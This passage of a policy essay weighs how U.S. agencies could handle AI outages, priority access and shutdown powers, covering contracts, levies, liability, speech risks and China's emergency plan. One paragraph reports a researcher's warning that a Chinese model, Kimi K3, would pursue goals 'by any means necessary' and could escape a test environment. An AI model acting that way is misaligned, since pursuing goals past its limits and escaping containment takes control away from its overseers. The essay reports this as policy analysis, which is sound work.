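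CISA would be the better choice for outage notices and priority access, because both depend on knowing who the emergency users are. Commerce is better placed to judge whether a model is dangerous, if Congress gives its testing center a legal mandate and more staff. Companies should be able to reach both agencies through a single emergency contact, to avoid the confusion Hundt describes.

### What contracts can do without a new law

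The government can write AI emergency terms into its contracts without waiting for Congress. CISA could pay a provider to reserve capacity for hospitals, notify CISA within two hours of an outage and test a backup twice a year. If the provider broke these terms, CISA could withhold payment or sue. The contract could also require the provider to get the same promises from its cloud host.

Contracts bind only companies that want the government's business, so they are a poor way to collect outage reports from the whole industry. They also can't authorize an official to shut down a model that the government isn't buying, though a provider could agree to suspend a particular service on request. And they can lapse, as CISA's arrangement for regional carriers did.

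### Cost, liability and confidentiality

In the telephone programs, customers pay for priority repair and the government pays carriers for priority calling. For AI, providers should pay for their own outage reports, since software can produce most of the content. The public should pay for any capacity it wants kept on standby, because the provider could otherwise sell it.

Congress could raise the money with a small levy on AI providers, much as carriers pay into the universal service fund. OpenAI's revenue is about $50 billion a year, so a 0.1 percent levy would raise $50 million from that company alone, five times the budget of Commerce's testing center. Providers would probably pass some of the levy on to customers, which seems fair if those customers include the businesses that would otherwise compete with hospitals for capacity.

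Providers also need legal protection when they obey an emergency order. If the government orders a model shut down and a business loses money as a result, the business shouldn't be able to sue the provider for complying. Section 706 already gives carriers this protection for priority orders, and the Defense Production Act does the same for companies that follow orders under it. For AI, the protection should cover only what the order required. A provider whose carelessness made the order necessary should still be liable for that carelessness, and the government should compensate people harmed by an order it had no good reason to issue.

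Companies may say as little as possible in their reports if plaintiffs can use them in court. According to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026), the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI addresses this by stating that a report is not an admission of wrongdoing. The same rule would be sensible for the United States, as long as courts can still get the underlying server logs.

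Reports that name hospitals and their suppliers should stay confidential, but an official's promise alone can't guarantee that. Public records laws may require disclosure unless Congress or an existing exemption protects the information. The agency also has to keep its own systems secure. Nextgov/FCW reported in October that a leak of DHS records had exposed employees' contact details and sensitive information about their jobs. A provider would reasonably ask what had changed since then before telling DHS which data centers serve which hospitals.

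### Large companies, speech, and models beyond the government's reach

One objection to all of these duties is that they would help the biggest AI companies. If compliance cost $2 million a year, that would be 0.004 percent of OpenAI's revenue but 10 percent for a startup with $20 million in revenue. Hundt says that a broad AI law would benefit companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic.

Exempting small companies solves most of this for outage reports. Government purchases are harder to fix because an agency that needs dependable capacity will tend to buy it from the largest providers, just as priority calling depends mostly on three national carriers. The agency could reserve part of the budget for smaller providers. It could also publish a common format for priority requests so that a hospital can switch providers, but some concentration is likely even with both measures.

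A more serious objection is that emergency powers would give officials leverage over speech. The FCC's recent treatment of broadcasters makes this easy to imagine. In October 2026, former senior FCC officials from both parties condemned Carr's comments to broadcasters about their reporting on political polls (Law360's *Ex-FCC Leaders Slam Carr Poll Threats*). In November, Senator Richard Blumenthal said the FCC's investigations of broadcasters had chilled free speech (Law360's *Sen. Blumenthal Demands FCC Response To Inquiries*).

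An AI provider is more like a broadcaster than a telephone company in that officials have a political reason to influence what it says. They gain little political advantage from deciding which cable a carrier repairs first, but a model answers millions of questions about candidates, wars and the officials themselves. A statute forbidding the agency to consider what a model says about politics, the usual answer to this concern, would help in court. But the threat of an investigation can change a company's behavior without any order for a judge to review.

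How much leverage officials gain depends on the duty. A report that 5 percent of requests failed gives them little, because it contains no information about anyone's opinions, but the power to shut down a service gives them a great deal. The FCC's dealings with broadcasters are therefore a good reason not to give it that power, although giving it to a cabinet secretary instead wouldn't remove the danger. Requiring written reasons, prompt publication and a short deadline for court review would reduce that danger more than the choice of agency would.

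The last objection is that the duties would miss open-weight and foreign models. In August Representative Khanna (2026) asked the Commerce Department about its testing center, which had no leader, and quoted a researcher's warning about Kimi K3, a Chinese model. The researcher said the model would follow a goal "by any means necessary" and lacked the guardrails to stop it from escaping a test environment. If the government shut down a safer American model, some of its users might switch to a model like Kimi K3.

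A duty to report outages would leave only a small gap for foreign models if it fell on whoever hosts the model, because that would include an American company that offers Kimi to the public. Shutdown powers would leave a much larger gap. Officials could order American hosts to stop offering a foreign model, but they couldn't fine a company with no American business or recall downloaded copies. A shutdown law would still be useful against the large American services that most people use, but its supporters shouldn't describe it as control over AI in general.

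### China's emergency plan

China has made AI part of its general emergency planning. Its National Emergency Response Plan of February 2025 lists AI security incidents alongside earthquakes and infectious diseases among the dangers that require "mass monitoring and prevention", as Zhang and colleagues explain. In April Xi Jinping called for systems to monitor AI, warn of risks early and respond to emergencies. Guidelines issued in September sort AI incidents into ten categories and four levels of severity. They advise providers on how to prepare for, detect, respond to and recover from incidents.

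Chinese regulators can also withhold something close to a license. Companies must register models that could influence public opinion and pass a security assessment before offering them to the public. To pass, they must show, among other things, that the model upholds "core socialist values". The assessment gives officials power over dangerous models but also over political speech, which is what American critics fear.

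China has included AI emergencies in its national plan but has yet to settle much of what providers must do during one. Zhang and colleagues find that China's rules mostly target harmful content and ordinary security problems, and that its preparations for an AI catastrophe remain underdeveloped. They recommend that developers commit in advance to specific safety measures for each level of dangerous capability. The United States has detailed emergency duties for telephone companies, but no agency is clearly in charge when an AI service fails.
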